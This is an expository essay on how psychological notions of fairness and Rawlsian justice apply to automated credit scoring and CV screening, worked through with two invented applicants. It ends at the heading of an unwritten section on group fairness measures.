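# Distributive, procedural, interactional and informational fairness in automated credit and hiring decisions

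## What are the four notions of fairness, and where do they come from?

Lenders and employers leave many decisions about applicants to software. A bank's program turns a person's financial history into a score that determines whether the bank lends, and a recruiter's program sorts CVs and passes only some of them to a human reader. A decision is automated when software makes it, or effectively determines it, from data about the person. People who call such a decision unfair may mean different things, and psychologists who study justice at work commonly distinguish four kinds of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, meaning who gets the loan or the job. Procedural fairness concerns the method used to reach that outcome. Interactional fairness concerns whether the person is treated with respect, dignity and propriety. Informational fairness concerns whether the person is given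 honest, adequate and timely reasons for the decision.

Psychologists developed these notions for decisions that people make about other people. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) applied them to decisions made by software, using fictional cases that included a refused loan and a refused promotion. Their respondents seemed to use much the same notions to judge these decisions.

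Two invented applicants show how the notions differ. Ana drives a van for a living and applies online for a loan to replace it. The lender's software scores her 580, below the cut-off of 600, and the lender refuses her. Ben applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's screening software ranks his CV too low to pass on, and the employer rejects him before anyone has read his application. Each could make four complaints.

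| Notion | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | "I pay my bills as reliably as people who got the loan." | "I am better qualified than some of those they invited to interview." |
| Procedural | "They counted a debt that belongs to someone else, and nobody checked." | "They marked me down for a gap in my employment that has no bearing on the job." |
| Interactional | "They dealt with me as a number, and put an advertisement for a dearer loan under the refusal." | "I spent an evening on that application and no human being looked at it." |
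| Informational | "They told me my score was too low and nothing about what lowered it." | "They wrote that other candidates were a closer match, which could mean anything." |

Resolving one complaint may leave the others unresolved. The lender could tell Ana, promptly and courteously, that it refused her because of the debt on her file, but the refusal would still be based on a debt that isn't hers. Or the lender could correct the file, recalculate her score and still refuse her at 595.

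### From fair pay to fair treatment

Philosophers have argued about just shares since Plato at least. The psychological research began with wages. J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, set out the theory that others came to call equity theory. As Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, described it, a worker brings inputs to a job, such as education, experience and effort, and receives outcomes, such as pay, status and a walnut desk instead of a metal one. The worker then looks at someone else, usually a colleague, and compares. In the form that became standard, the exchange is equitable when the two ratios match:

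outcome of Person ÷ input of Person = outcome of Other ÷ input of Other

Suppose that hours are the only input and pay the only outcome. A woman who works 40 hours for £800 and a man who works 30 hours for £600 both have a ratio of 20, so the exchange is equitable although she takes home more. If his pay rises to £750, his ratio becomes 25 against her 20, and she has a grievance. Adams held that the man would feel the inequity too, though he would probably tolerate more of it than she would, since people can put some overpayment down to good fortune. He cited observations that British workers paid 10 per cent less than the equitable level had an active sense of grievance, while those paid 10 to 15 per cent above it felt favoured and somewhat uneasy.

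In his 1963 paper, Adams classed inputs and outcomes as "high" or "low" and gave each pairing of Person and Other an inequity of 0, 1 or 2, without using a ratio. His values match the ratio version if low counts as 1 and high as 2. The two people's ratios are then equal when the inequity is 0, differ by a factor of two when it is 1, and differ by a factor of four when it is 2.

Adams's theory deals entirely with what the worker perceives. He described bank clerks in Paris who did identical work for identical wages. Some came from Paris and some from the provinces, and the Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank's managers knew where everyone came from but did not think it relevant. Adams still counted this as a real case of inequity because the Parisian clerks felt it. He had set out to explain when people feel unfairly paid, and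 left open whether they are right.

Proportion is only one standard for a fair share. In 1975 the social psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three. The equity rule gives to each in proportion to contribution, the equality rule gives everyone the same, and the need rule gives most to those who need most. If three colleagues who did a half, a third and a sixth of the work share a £900 bonus, equity gives them £450, £300 and £150, while equality gives them £300 each. Need could give the largest part to the one who did least, if he has a sick child to support. Deutsch expected people to favour equity when the aim is productivity, equality when it is good relations within the group, and need when it is the members' welfare.

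Commercial lenders and employers mostly say they follow something like the equity rule, lending to people who are creditworthy and hiring people who are able. Ana appeals to need when she says she will lose her living without a van, but her credit score does not measure need. Even the equity rule must be broadened to cover her case, because Adams's inputs are things a worker brings to the exchange, whereas a credit score estimates how likely Ana is to repay money she has not yet received.

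Deutsch's rules, like Adams's formula, concern only the outcome. The study of fair procedures came from law. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker published research on how disputants react to legal procedures, and reported that people would give up control over the verdict as long as they could control how their own case was presented. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, described this work as the start of a second wave of research, because it showed that the fairness of a procedure affects how people react to the result and to those responsible for it.

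In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, turned this point into an objection to equity theory. He argued that the theory recognised only one distributive rule, ignored the procedure behind a distribution, and exaggerated how much fairness matters in social life. The second objection changed the field most. If Ana really is a poor risk, but the lender's software scored her correctly only by luck, using another woman's file, comparing ratios would not reveal the error. Leventhal extended the study of procedure from courtrooms to organisations and listed six conditions that a fair procedure should meet, including consistency, accuracy and some way to correct mistakes. He still thought that outcomes matter more than procedures when people judge overall fairness.

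A manager can be rude or evasive even when carrying out a well-designed procedure. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag proposed that the quality of this encounter is a third kind of justice, which they named interactional. They thought people judge their boss by how the boss treats them, and the organisation by its procedures. Their notion covered both courtesy and explanation. In 1993 Jerald Greenberg, who had given the field its name of "organisational justice", split it into interpersonal justice, which is politeness, dignity and respect, and informational justice, which is explanation of the procedure or the outcome. He argued that the two are logically distinct and seemed to work differently: sensitive treatment makes a bad outcome easier to bear, while an explanation gives people the information they need to judge the procedure.

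### How far apart the four are in the data

By the end of the 1990s researchers had four notions of fairness but no agreed way to measure them. In 2001 Jason Colquitt, a management scholar, published a questionnaire that became the usual measure. Respondents rate statements about a particular decision on a five-point scale from "to a small extent" to "to a large extent". The distributive items cover how far the outcome reflects the respondent's effort. The procedural items cover whether respondents could express their views and whether the procedures were free of bias. The interpersonal items cover politeness, respect and the absence of improper remarks. The informational items cover whether the person in charge was candid and explained the procedures thoroughly and in good time. Ana would have trouble answering the interpersonal and informational items because they refer to a "he" or "she"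 who carried out the procedure.

Colquitt tried the questionnaire at a university and in a workplace, and found that four underlying dimensions explained the pattern of answers better than one, two or three. Colquitt (2015) later pointed out that the items measure how far decision-makers kept to the rules of justice but not how far they broke them, so a low score for respect could mean either indifference or insult.

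*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a larger test from the same year, pooled the results of 183 studies published between 1975 and 1999. One aim was to find out whether people who rate a decision as fair in one respect simply rate it as fair in all of them. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The corrected figures below estimate what the correlation would be if the questionnaires had no random error.

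| Perceptions compared | Observed correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal and informational | .57 | .66 |
| Distributive and procedural, all measures of procedure pooled | .56 | .67 |
| Distributive and procedural, direct ratings of the procedure's fairness | .48 | .57 |
| Interpersonal and procedural, direct ratings | .56 | .63 |
| Informational and procedural, direct ratings | .51 | .58 |
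| Distributive and informational | .39 | .46 |
| Distributive and interpersonal | .38 | .42 |

Psychologists conventionally call a correlation above .50 strong. But a corrected correlation of .66 means that the two ratings share only about 44 per cent of their variation, so they do not measure a single opinion. Some of the overlap also comes from how researchers measured procedural justice. Its corrected correlation with distributive justice was .77 when they combined voice, rules and courtesy into a single index, but .34 when they measured only people's control over presenting their case.

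Colquitt and colleagues then added the theories in historical order to measure how much each contributed. Thibaut and Walker's factor explained 26 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought a procedure was. Leventhal's conditions added 21 percentage points, and interpersonal and informational justice together added 6. These figures depend heavily on the order, because any variation that several factors could explain is attributed to the one entered first. Based on the same corrected correlations, interpersonal justice would explain about 40 per cent if it were entered first, well above the 26 per cent for Thibaut and Walker's factor.

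People who thought the outcome was fairer also tended to think the method was fairer. Ratings of distributive justice alone explained 33 per cent of the variation in procedural ratings, and all the other factors together explained another 24 per cent. Of those other factors, only Leventhal's conditions and interpersonal treatment had a sizeable independent effect, while explanations had very little. These correlations cannot show whether people excuse the method because they like the result or accept the result because they trust the method.

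How strongly each of the four correlates with people's reactions also depends on the reaction. Satisfaction with the outcome correlated most strongly with distributive justice (.52), followed by procedural (.40), informational (.27) and interpersonal justice (.19). When people evaluated their own supervisor, all four mattered about equally. When they evaluated the management or the system in general, informational justice had the strongest correlation (.42) and interpersonal justice the weakest (.20). Leventhal's expectation that outcomes would dominate held for two of the eleven reactions the team examined.

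The figures for management and the system come from research on fairness at work, much of it on employees who have a continuing relationship with the organisation. Ana and Ben are outsiders who may have no further dealings with the organisations that assessed them. The figures are therefore not enough to predict how people will react to software, or to conclude that because an automated refusal involves no supervisor, Ana's lender should put giving reasons ahead of being polite.

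### Is interactional fairness a separate kind?

Researchers have disagreed about whether interactional justice is separate from procedural justice almost since Bies and Moag proposed the distinction. Bies withdrew the claim in a 1990 review written with Tom Tyler, and by the late 1990s it was common to treat interactional justice as the social side of procedural justice. On this view, a procedure includes how people carry it out, so a judge's contempt is a flaw in the hearing itself. Many researchers therefore measured both with one combined scale, which made it impossible to tell whether they differ.

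Researchers who measured the types of fairness separately found differences between them. In a survey of 404 American workers, Steven Blader and Tyler found that people's views of the system's rules were statistically distinct from their views of their own leader's conduct. Suzanne Masterson and her co-workers found that fair procedures made employees feel supported by the organisation, while fair treatment improved their relationship with their supervisor. Cohen-Charash and Spector (2001), in *The Role of Justice in Organizations*, pooled 190 samples with 64,757 participants and concluded that distinguishing between distributive, procedural and interactional justice was justified. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, kept all four dimensions in their review of 493 samples.

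The best argument in the 2001 figures for keeping the four notions separate is that distributive and procedural justice, which hardly anyone proposes to merge, correlate as highly (.67, corrected) as interpersonal and informational justice do (.66). Neither interpersonal nor informational justice correlated significantly more strongly with procedural justice than distributive justice did. Anyone who merges either of them with procedural justice because the ratings overlap should be willing to merge distributive justice with it too.

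Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose have come close to accepting that conclusion. They regard the distinction between procedure and outcome as useful but sometimes overdrawn, because the same event can count as either. If a company gives staff more of a say in their appraisals, it changes a procedure, but the change is also an outcome that staff may have wanted for years. Ben's case has the same ambiguity. A human reading of his CV is a step in the employer's procedure, and it is also a benefit that the software allocated to other applicants but not to him. He might also call the lack of a human reading disrespectful.

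Automated decisions give another reason to keep the notions apart, one that does not depend on the correlations. A manager who takes the trouble to explain a decision will often be courteous about it, so employees' ratings of explanation and courtesy would tend to rise and fall together even if they measured different things. Software can separate explanation from courtesy, since a lender can generate a detailed list of reasons for refusing Ana without anyone at the company having thought about her.

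### What the scales measure, and what the labels mean

All of this research is about perceived fairness. Wiseman and Stillwell (2022), in *Organizational Justice*, define their subject as an individual's perception that a standard of fairness has been met, and Colquitt and colleagues call justice in this field "socially constructed", meaning that an act counts as just if most people perceive it to be so. This is a reasonable way to define a survey variable, but as an account of what fairness is, it would imply that the Parisian clerks deserved more money if enough people in the bank had agreed with them. Researchers can use the scales to establish that people care about reasons separately from results, and roughly how much. But a high average rating can't establish whether it was fair to refuse Ana, because that depends on what lenders owe to applicants.

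Psychologists use "justice" and "fairness" almost interchangeably in this work. "Equity" sometimes means distributive fairness as a whole and sometimes, as with Adams and Deutsch, only the rule of proportion. "Interactional" is the most confusing label. Bies and Moag included explanations in it, and a lot of later work still uses it to cover both interpersonal and informational justice. Binns and colleagues use it only for dignity and respect and treat explanations separately as informational. Their usage is more convenient for software because it separates Ana's complaint about being a number from her complaint about missing reasons.

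The meanings shift more between psychology and computer science. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of how people perceive automated decisions. They describe interpersonal fairness as respecting privacy and not using protected data, which has little to do with politeness. They also found that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of which data go into the model, while social scientists would also include consistency and the possibility of reversing a decision. A lender using the narrower definition might claim that its procedure was fairer once it stopped feeding Ana's postcode into its model, even if she still couldn't get the other woman's debt removed from her file.

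## What does Rawls add, and does his theory apply to a bank or an employer?

Researchers who want a theory of what lenders and employers owe applicants often turn to the American philosopher John Rawls. He wrote about the institutions of a whole society, not lenders, so it is unclear at first whether his theory applies to Ana.

### The original position and the two principles

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. In this imaginary situation, which he called the original position, people choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, wealth, intelligence and strength, and even what they will want from life. Each tries to do as well as possible for themselves, but nobody can tailor the rules to their own position because nobody knows what it will be. Rawls thought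 that principles chosen under such fair conditions would be principles of justice. He called the theory "justice as fairness", but warned that the phrase does not make justice and fairness the same concept.

Rawls argued that the parties would reject a rule of maximising total well-being, because none of them would accept worse lifelong prospects just so that others could gain more. They would choose two principles instead. The liberty principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech. The other principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions, which Rawls called fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. Liberty has priority over both conditions, so a society may not restrict free speech to make its poorest members richer. Fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle.

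Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their family. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) retells Bernard Williams's example of a society that admires warriors. Any child may compete to become one, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. The contest satisfies formal equality of opportunity because it rewards skill, but it fails Rawls's condition because the children's prospects depend on their family. Most of what this condition requires has to happen in schools and homes, before anyone applies for a job.

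The difference principle requires inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Suppose a society can choose between three economic systems. The table shows the yearly income, in thousands of pounds, that people in three groups of equal size can expect under each system.

| System | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 26 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 22 | 60 | 150 |

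A society that follows the difference principle chooses system B. System C produces more in total and system A has no inequality, but the worst-off group does worse under both. Rawls would also count "primary goods" other than income, including rights, liberties, opportunities and the social conditions of self-respect.

### A cake, a trial and a bet

Rawls also distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. If two people want to share a cake equally, one can cut it and the other choose first. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for the right result and the procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since courts should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules gets every verdict right. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. Gambling has no independent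 standard for who should end up with the money. If the bets are fair and the players keep to the rules, any result is fair, and Rawls called this pure procedural justice. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, gives another of his examples, a lottery in which every ticket has an equal chance.

Lending is not a case of perfect procedural justice, because no lender can be certain who will repay. It is a case of imperfect procedural justice only if "would repay" is a standard of justice, as guilt is in a trial. The right result would then be a loan for everyone who would repay, and the software sometimes misses it. But whether someone would repay may matter only because the lender wants its money back, and not as a standard of justice.

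There is some reason to treat repayment or good work as more than the firm's own standard. A loan that Ana can't repay would harm her, and other borrowers would pay for the loss through higher rates. Ben's future colleagues also have reasons to want a supervisor who can run a warehouse safely. The standard can also conflict with the firm's interest. A lender may earn more from a customer who pays late and runs up charges than from one who pays on time, and an employer with prejudiced customers may earn more by rejecting a good salesman with a foreign accent. If the software predicts profit, it selects for something other than repayment or good work, and the comparison with a trial no longer helps the firm.

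A harder problem is that the standard has to be independent of the procedure. Whether a defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on what the court does, but whether Ana would repay depends partly on the lender. As Arif Khan and colleagues point out, a lender that sees a bad credit record may charge a very high rate, which makes default more likely and the record worse. Ana might manage the repayments at 8 per cent and fail at 30. "Would repay" is therefore an incomplete standard until someone decides what terms it is fair to offer her.

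Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, objects to prediction itself. He argues that Rawls requires us to treat people as free, and that we cannot do this while treating them as predictable. Free people, in this sense, can form and revise their own aims and make claims on their own authority. His example is a court that denies bail because software estimates a 75 per cent chance that the defendant will flee. Applied to credit, the argument seems to rule out too much, because a loan officer who studies Ana's accounts and decides that she will probably default is also making a prediction. Schultz allows that a human decision may be fair if the decision-maker has reasons beyond the software's output, but a lender's further reasons, such as an applicant's falling income, will mostly be grounds for another prediction.

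In hiring, there can also be more suitable applicants than posts. If forty people would do one job well, their suitability does not determine who should get it. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a law firm that shortlists every certified paralegal and then draws lots for interviews. The certification stage is imperfect procedural justice, and the draw is pure procedural justice. Ben would have no complaint about the result if he had lost such a draw, but he has one if the software broke the tie by counting a career gap that has no bearing on the work.

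### Can the mistakes fall evenly?

Suppose that people are entitled to a loan if they would repay it. Some mistakes are unavoidable, and Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, proved that it is impossible in general to spread them evenly, so that equally deserving applicants have the same chance whatever group they belong to. Their main example is a criminal trial, but the proof also covers hiring and other yes-or-no decisions.

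Let J = 1 if an applicant merits the loan, X = 1 if her file meets the software's criterion, and U = 1 if the lender approves her. "Merit" here means whatever justifies unequal treatment, which could be reliability, need or effort. The proof is as follows.

1. The software is deterministic, so U = 1 exactly when X = 1.
2. Group fairness requires that, among people with the same J, the chance of approval does not vary with any other feature.
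3. X is another such feature. Among people with J = 1, those with X = 1 are certain of approval and those with X = 0 have no chance.
4. The procedure is therefore unfair unless everyone with J = 1 has the same X, and everyone with J = 0 has the same X.

Only a few procedures pass. The software can be perfect, so that X always equals J, or degenerate, so that it approves everyone or no one. Software that approved exactly the wrong people would also pass, but Cangiotti and Loi set such perverse cases aside. The argument does not apply to a lottery, because no fact about the applicant determines the result before the draw.

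In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 800 would repay. The software approves 700 of those 800 and 50 of the 200 who would default. Ana is one of the 100 reliable applicants it rejects. A lottery for the same 750 loans would give everyone a 75 per cent chance, but it would reject 200 reliable applicants instead of 100 and give 150 loans to people who default instead of 50. Weighting the lottery by credit score would reduce the losses but bring back the unfairness, because reliable people with low scores would again have worse odds than those with high scores.

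A credit score tracks repayment to some degree, so one could object that it is not arbitrary. Cangiotti and Loi answer that sex might also correlate with repayment, and most people would still think it unfair to decide by sex. This shows that some useful predictors are objectionable, but not that all of them are. Cangiotti and Loi favour a more modest conclusion, which I think is right, that a theory of who merits a loan cannot by itself determine which groups a lender must treat evenly. A lender can still treat men and women evenly, but the statistical measures of fairness in common use compare only a short list of groups, and some other argument is needed to decide which groups belong on it.

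*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) separates the two questions in a similar way. A theory of distributive justice describes an ideal pattern. No real system achieves that pattern, and fairness measures concern how a system deviates from it. On this view, Ana would have to show both that some theory entitles her to a loan and that the lender's errors fall unfairly on people like her.

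### An attempt at pure procedural justice

Cangiotti and Loi's proof leaves out pure procedural justice, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to build on in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*. They regard automated decision-making as a "microcosm of social institutions" and require the process that generates the data and the prediction to satisfy fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle.

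Tang and colleagues' method starts with a diagram in which arrows show what causes what, and somebody marks each arrow as objectionable or neutral. In Ben's case, the arrow from career gap to ranking might be objectionable and the arrow from experience to ranking neutral. Earlier methods trained the model under a constraint that cancels the effect of, say, an applicant's sex along the objectionable paths. In a simple linear example, Tang and colleagues found that such constraints also changed the weights on neutral arrows. The changes differed from one solution to another, and there was no good reason to prefer any of the solutions. Ben's experience might then count for less, although nobody had objected to counting it. They call these changes to neutral arrows disguised procedural unfairness. Their remedy is to train the model without the constraint and then send the same fixed reference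 value along each objectionable arrow for every applicant, choosing the values that most benefit the least advantaged. The program would then rank everyone as if they had, for instance, no career gap, without changing the weight on experience.

This is a sensible repair, but it does not make hiring like a fair bet, because the model still predicts a target, such as good performance, which serves as an independent standard. Somebody must also make the moral judgement about which arrows are objectionable, and the paper gives no procedure for making it. Rawls also thought that a distribution of income could be a matter of pure procedural justice only where the surrounding institutions were just, and a single employer can't provide those institutions.

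### The basic-structure objection

Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure of society. Schultz lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, the legal forms of property, the economic structure and the family. Everyone is born into some position within these institutions, and their prospects depend heavily on that position. A bank is not an institution of this kind. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, therefore objects that researchers are applying principles meant for major social institutions to much smaller problems. He considers it an open question whether anyone can justify this.

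There are reasons besides size to doubt that the difference principle applies to a single firm. The parties in the original position accept the principle because they are choosing once, for life, with a great deal to lose. A lender that changes its cut-off can change it back next month, and Ana can apply somewhere else. The lender also doesn't know who the least advantaged are. Rawls meant the people with the worst prospects in society, many of whom never apply for a loan, and the poorest applicants to a lender for wealthy customers may be comfortable. Finally, each firm controls only a small part of anyone's prospects. A society can let firms pursue profit under fair laws and use taxes, schools and public services to help those with least, a job a bank would do badly. Rawls warned that his principles might not suit private associations.

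Michelson adds that Rawls was describing an ideal society, so his theory gives limited guidance to a decision-maker in a society with a history of discrimination. He also mentions two critics who thought Rawls had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Susan Moller Okin argued that he overlooked injustice to women within the family, and G. A. Cohen argued that he allowed too much inequality by giving weight to individual self-interest. If they are right, a bank can't claim exemption from principles of justice just because it is a bank. But anyone who relies on Okin or Cohen is revising Rawls's theory, and needs a separate argument for what the revised principles would require of a lender.

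One reply is that credit and hiring systems are part of the basic structure. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) cites a definition that includes the laws and conventions regulating markets, and counts technology as part of the structure because it shapes markets, laws and the family. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, accepts that most algorithms have a narrower scope than Rawls's theory, but points out that companies also affect how society is structured. Neither argument is enough as it stands, because something can transform markets, as shipping containers did, without anyone applying the difference principle to it.

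The reply is much stronger when it is based on scale. If one lender refuses Ana, she can try another, but if nearly all lenders buy the same score from the same company, the next one will refuse her for the same reason. The score then works like a public rule about who may borrow. Ben is in the same position if most warehouses use one company's screening software. In these conditions, Rawls's principles apply to the credit system and the laws behind it. A legislator could ask whether people with the worst prospects would do better if lenders had to take rent payments into account. This doesn't mean that Ana's lender, acting alone, must lend to her with a score of 595.

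Legal scholars David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana similarly hold that the difference principle should help to determine the law of property, contract and torts, a view Freeman (2024) discusses in *A Response*. Freeman and Samuel Scheffler have defended similar views with modest departures. Loans and jobs are contracts, so on this view Rawls's principles apply to lenders and employers through the rules that legislators and courts make for them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) claims more broadly that choosing the criteria for an allocation by AI is a judgement about justice and not just a technical step. That is also true when a single employer chooses the criteria, but it leaves open whether Rawls's principles are the right ones to apply.

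Even if credit and hiring systems belong to the basic structure, applying the difference principle to each separately can defeat the principle's purpose. Suppose a loan system and a hiring system each have two settings, which give two groups the following benefits.

| Setting | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, setting 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Loans, setting 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Jobs, setting 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Jobs, setting 2 | 8 | 2 |

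Designers who look only at their own system and maximise the result for its worse-off group will choose setting 1 in both cases, leaving each group with 6. Choosing setting 2 in both cases would give each group 10. Franke (2024) named this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. A reply to him, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

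### What machine-learning researchers borrow

Many machine-learning papers still apply the difference principle locally. In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) divide people by protected group and true outcome. In lending, this could give four subgroups: men who would repay, women who would repay, men who would default and women who would default. Their "Rawls classifier" is the program whose highest subgroup error rate is as low as possible. By this test, a program with an error rate of 18 per cent in all four subgroups is better than one with rates of 5, 30, 10 and 10 per cent, although it makes more mistakes overall if the subgroups are equal in size.

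Rawls's "worst-off" are people with the poorest prospects in life, but here the term refers to the people about whom the software is most often wrong, who could be rich applicants with complicated finances. Shah and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, at least two subgroups share the highest error rate, one for each true outcome. In lending, one of the "most disadvantaged" groups will therefore consist of people who would default, and their disadvantage is that the lender approves too many of them. An unaffordable loan can do harm, but that is a strange way to identify the least advantaged. Looking only at the single worst-off group is also narrower than Rawls intended. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefit of a group that includes more than the very worst off.

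Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, examined a similar use of Rawls in a program that suggests the next word in a text message. Its designers treated accuracy as a resource and used the difference principle to distribute it between speakers of African-American English and of Standard American English. Lundgard found that they had skipped the principles that Rawls ranks first and had substituted accuracy for primary goods. He also doubted that a theory of social justice applies to a messaging app. He concluded that the designers had misapplied Rawls, but did not decide whether the theory itself is flawed.

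His other example is closer to Ben's case. A recruitment platform sends out online tests and makes sure that disabled applicants get a fair number of them. The tests don't work with screen-reading software, so a blind applicant receives the opportunity but can't use it. Lundgard connects this with Amartya Sen's criticism of Rawls, that we should judge justice by what people can do with their resources and not only by the resources they hold. Rawls's defenders reply that a measure of justice must be public and easy to check, and that abilities are harder to compare than incomes. Sen's point seems decisive for the blind applicant, because counting the tests sent out doesn't show whether the applicant can use them.

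Some uses of Rawls stay closer to his theory. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes how Buijsman uses Rawls to choose between fairness measures for a bank, by asking which version of the algorithm leaves the marginalised group in the best financial position. This test at least compares money, which is a primary good in Rawls's theory, unlike an error rate.

Fair equality of opportunity loses even more of its meaning when researchers apply it to automated decisions. As Arif Khan and colleagues explain, by the time software assesses an applicant it is too late to give her a better education. Researchers have therefore turned the principle into a constraint on the decision itself, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in each. The constraint may be worth adopting, but it doesn't provide the better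 schooling that the principle requires, and an employer still needs people who can do the job now.

Applications of Rawls to algorithms usually leave out his liberty principle. *Measuring the right thing* calls it less applicable to algorithms that support hiring. Arif Khan and colleagues give a good counterexample, in which software that checks social media could infer a disability from an applicant's membership of a support group. The software might satisfy a statistical test of fairness and still limit freedom of association and speech by discouraging people from joining such groups or speaking openly.

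### Four other answers to Ana

Rawls's theory turns out to say more about the rules of credit than about one refusal. Four rival approaches address Ana's case more directly.

Desert theorists hold that people should get what they deserve, usually for what they have contributed or done. Another woman's debt can't reduce what Ana deserves, so the score of 580 wronged her. The corrected score of 595 is harder to judge. If she lost points by missing payments, the refusal may reflect her conduct, but if she lost them because she has rarely borrowed, she has done nothing to deserve a low score. People also probably don't deserve loans the way a runner deserves a prize. Paying her bills may earn Ana a good reputation without obliging any particular lender to act on it.

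Luck egalitarians think that inequalities are fair only if they result from people's responsible choices, and not from circumstances such as the family they were born into. They would ask why Ana is five points short, and would hold her responsible if she had taken out loans for holidays but not if she had fallen ill and couldn't drive. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people only with others in similar circumstances, so that Ana would compete with other drivers from poor families. Arif Khan and colleagues note that this gives no way to choose between the best applicants from different groups, and that effort and circumstance are often inseparable, as with a child of acrobats who practises hard because the family encourages it. A bank would also be lending to people who would have been reliable with better luck but may not be reliable now. If society owes Ana compensation for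 her illness, it seems fairer to pay for it through taxes than to charge whichever lender she approaches.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick rejected the idea that a just distribution must fit any pattern. On his entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfer, and the only remaining task is to rectify past violations. If the lender came by its money justly, it may refuse Ana for a bad reason or for none, and even the mistaken debt gives her no claim to a loan. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that, on the broader libertarian view, an employer would be free to discriminate by race in hiring. Many readers will reject the view for that reason, but its defenders can still fairly ask why Ana's need for a van should give her a claim on this lender's money in particular.

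Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care less about who holds what than about whether people can live together as equals. Lundgard quotes Anderson's argument that some injustices, such as stigma and exclusion, are not a matter of how resources are distributed and can't be fixed by redistributing them. On this view, one refusal at a score of 595 may be acceptable. It is worse if Ana can't get anyone to remove a stranger's debt from her file, because she is then subject to unaccountable power, and worse still if landlords and employers use the same score to turn her away. Approving her loan would not fix either problem. But this approach gives the lender almost no help in setting the cut-off.

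## Can an automated decision distribute loans or jobs fairly?

A lender has to choose a cut-off, and an employer has to choose criteria for ranking CVs. Deutsch's three rules of equity, equality and need are a natural guide to these choices, although none of them fits predictions well.

### Equity, equality and need

The equity rule rewards contribution, but Ana's score is only a forecast of her contribution. The scoring company based that forecast on how often past borrowers with files like hers defaulted. Even her own missed payments lower her score only because other people who missed payments later defaulted.

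Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, attributes the difficulty to a change in what counts as relevant. A recruiter who thinks about causes considers experience and ambition because they help people do the job, whereas a statistical model uses whatever correlates with doing the job well, whether or not it helps. If people with more than two credit cards have had payment trouble more often than people with one or two, the model assigns a higher risk to everyone with three cards, including those who have never missed a payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a stranger example, in which a bank's data happen to include several borrowers called Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so the model gives the next applicant with that name a worse score.

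A human employer who prefers experienced supervisors is also generalising, from how such supervisors have usually performed. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson thinks fairness permits generalisations, even about race or sex, if the decision-maker also pays attention to how this particular person has used their autonomy. That suggests a workable version of the equity rule for software, which would count what the applicant has done, such as paying bills on time or running a shift, and leave out names and postcodes.

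Under this version, people whose conduct has left few records will score badly, however careful they are. Hinsch gives the example of young people with no credit history. Conduct also depends on what other people allowed someone to do. Arif Khan and colleagues describe women in investment banking who get smaller portfolios and slower promotions than their male colleagues, then lose a formally fair competition for a senior post because they have achieved less. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

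Giving everyone an equal share is hard when a job can go to only one person, or when lending every applicant £500 would leave each of them unable to buy a van. The equality rule makes more sense when it gives people equal chances through a lottery, like the law firm's draw among certified paralegals. It can also apply to groups, so that a lender approves the same proportion of male and female applicants.

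Ana would choose need as the rule, but a loan has to be repaid, and a default would often do the most harm to the people who need money most. A public lender could respond to need with grants or lower interest. An employer could use need to choose between equally able applicants, though Ben's future colleagues would object if it counted for more than that. Need also affects how much harm a mistake does. A wrongful refusal may delay a well-paid professional by a few weeks but put Ana out of business. The philosopher Robert Long concludes that where errors harm one group more than another, a fair decision-maker should set different thresholds for the two groups.

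### Three measures of fairness between groups

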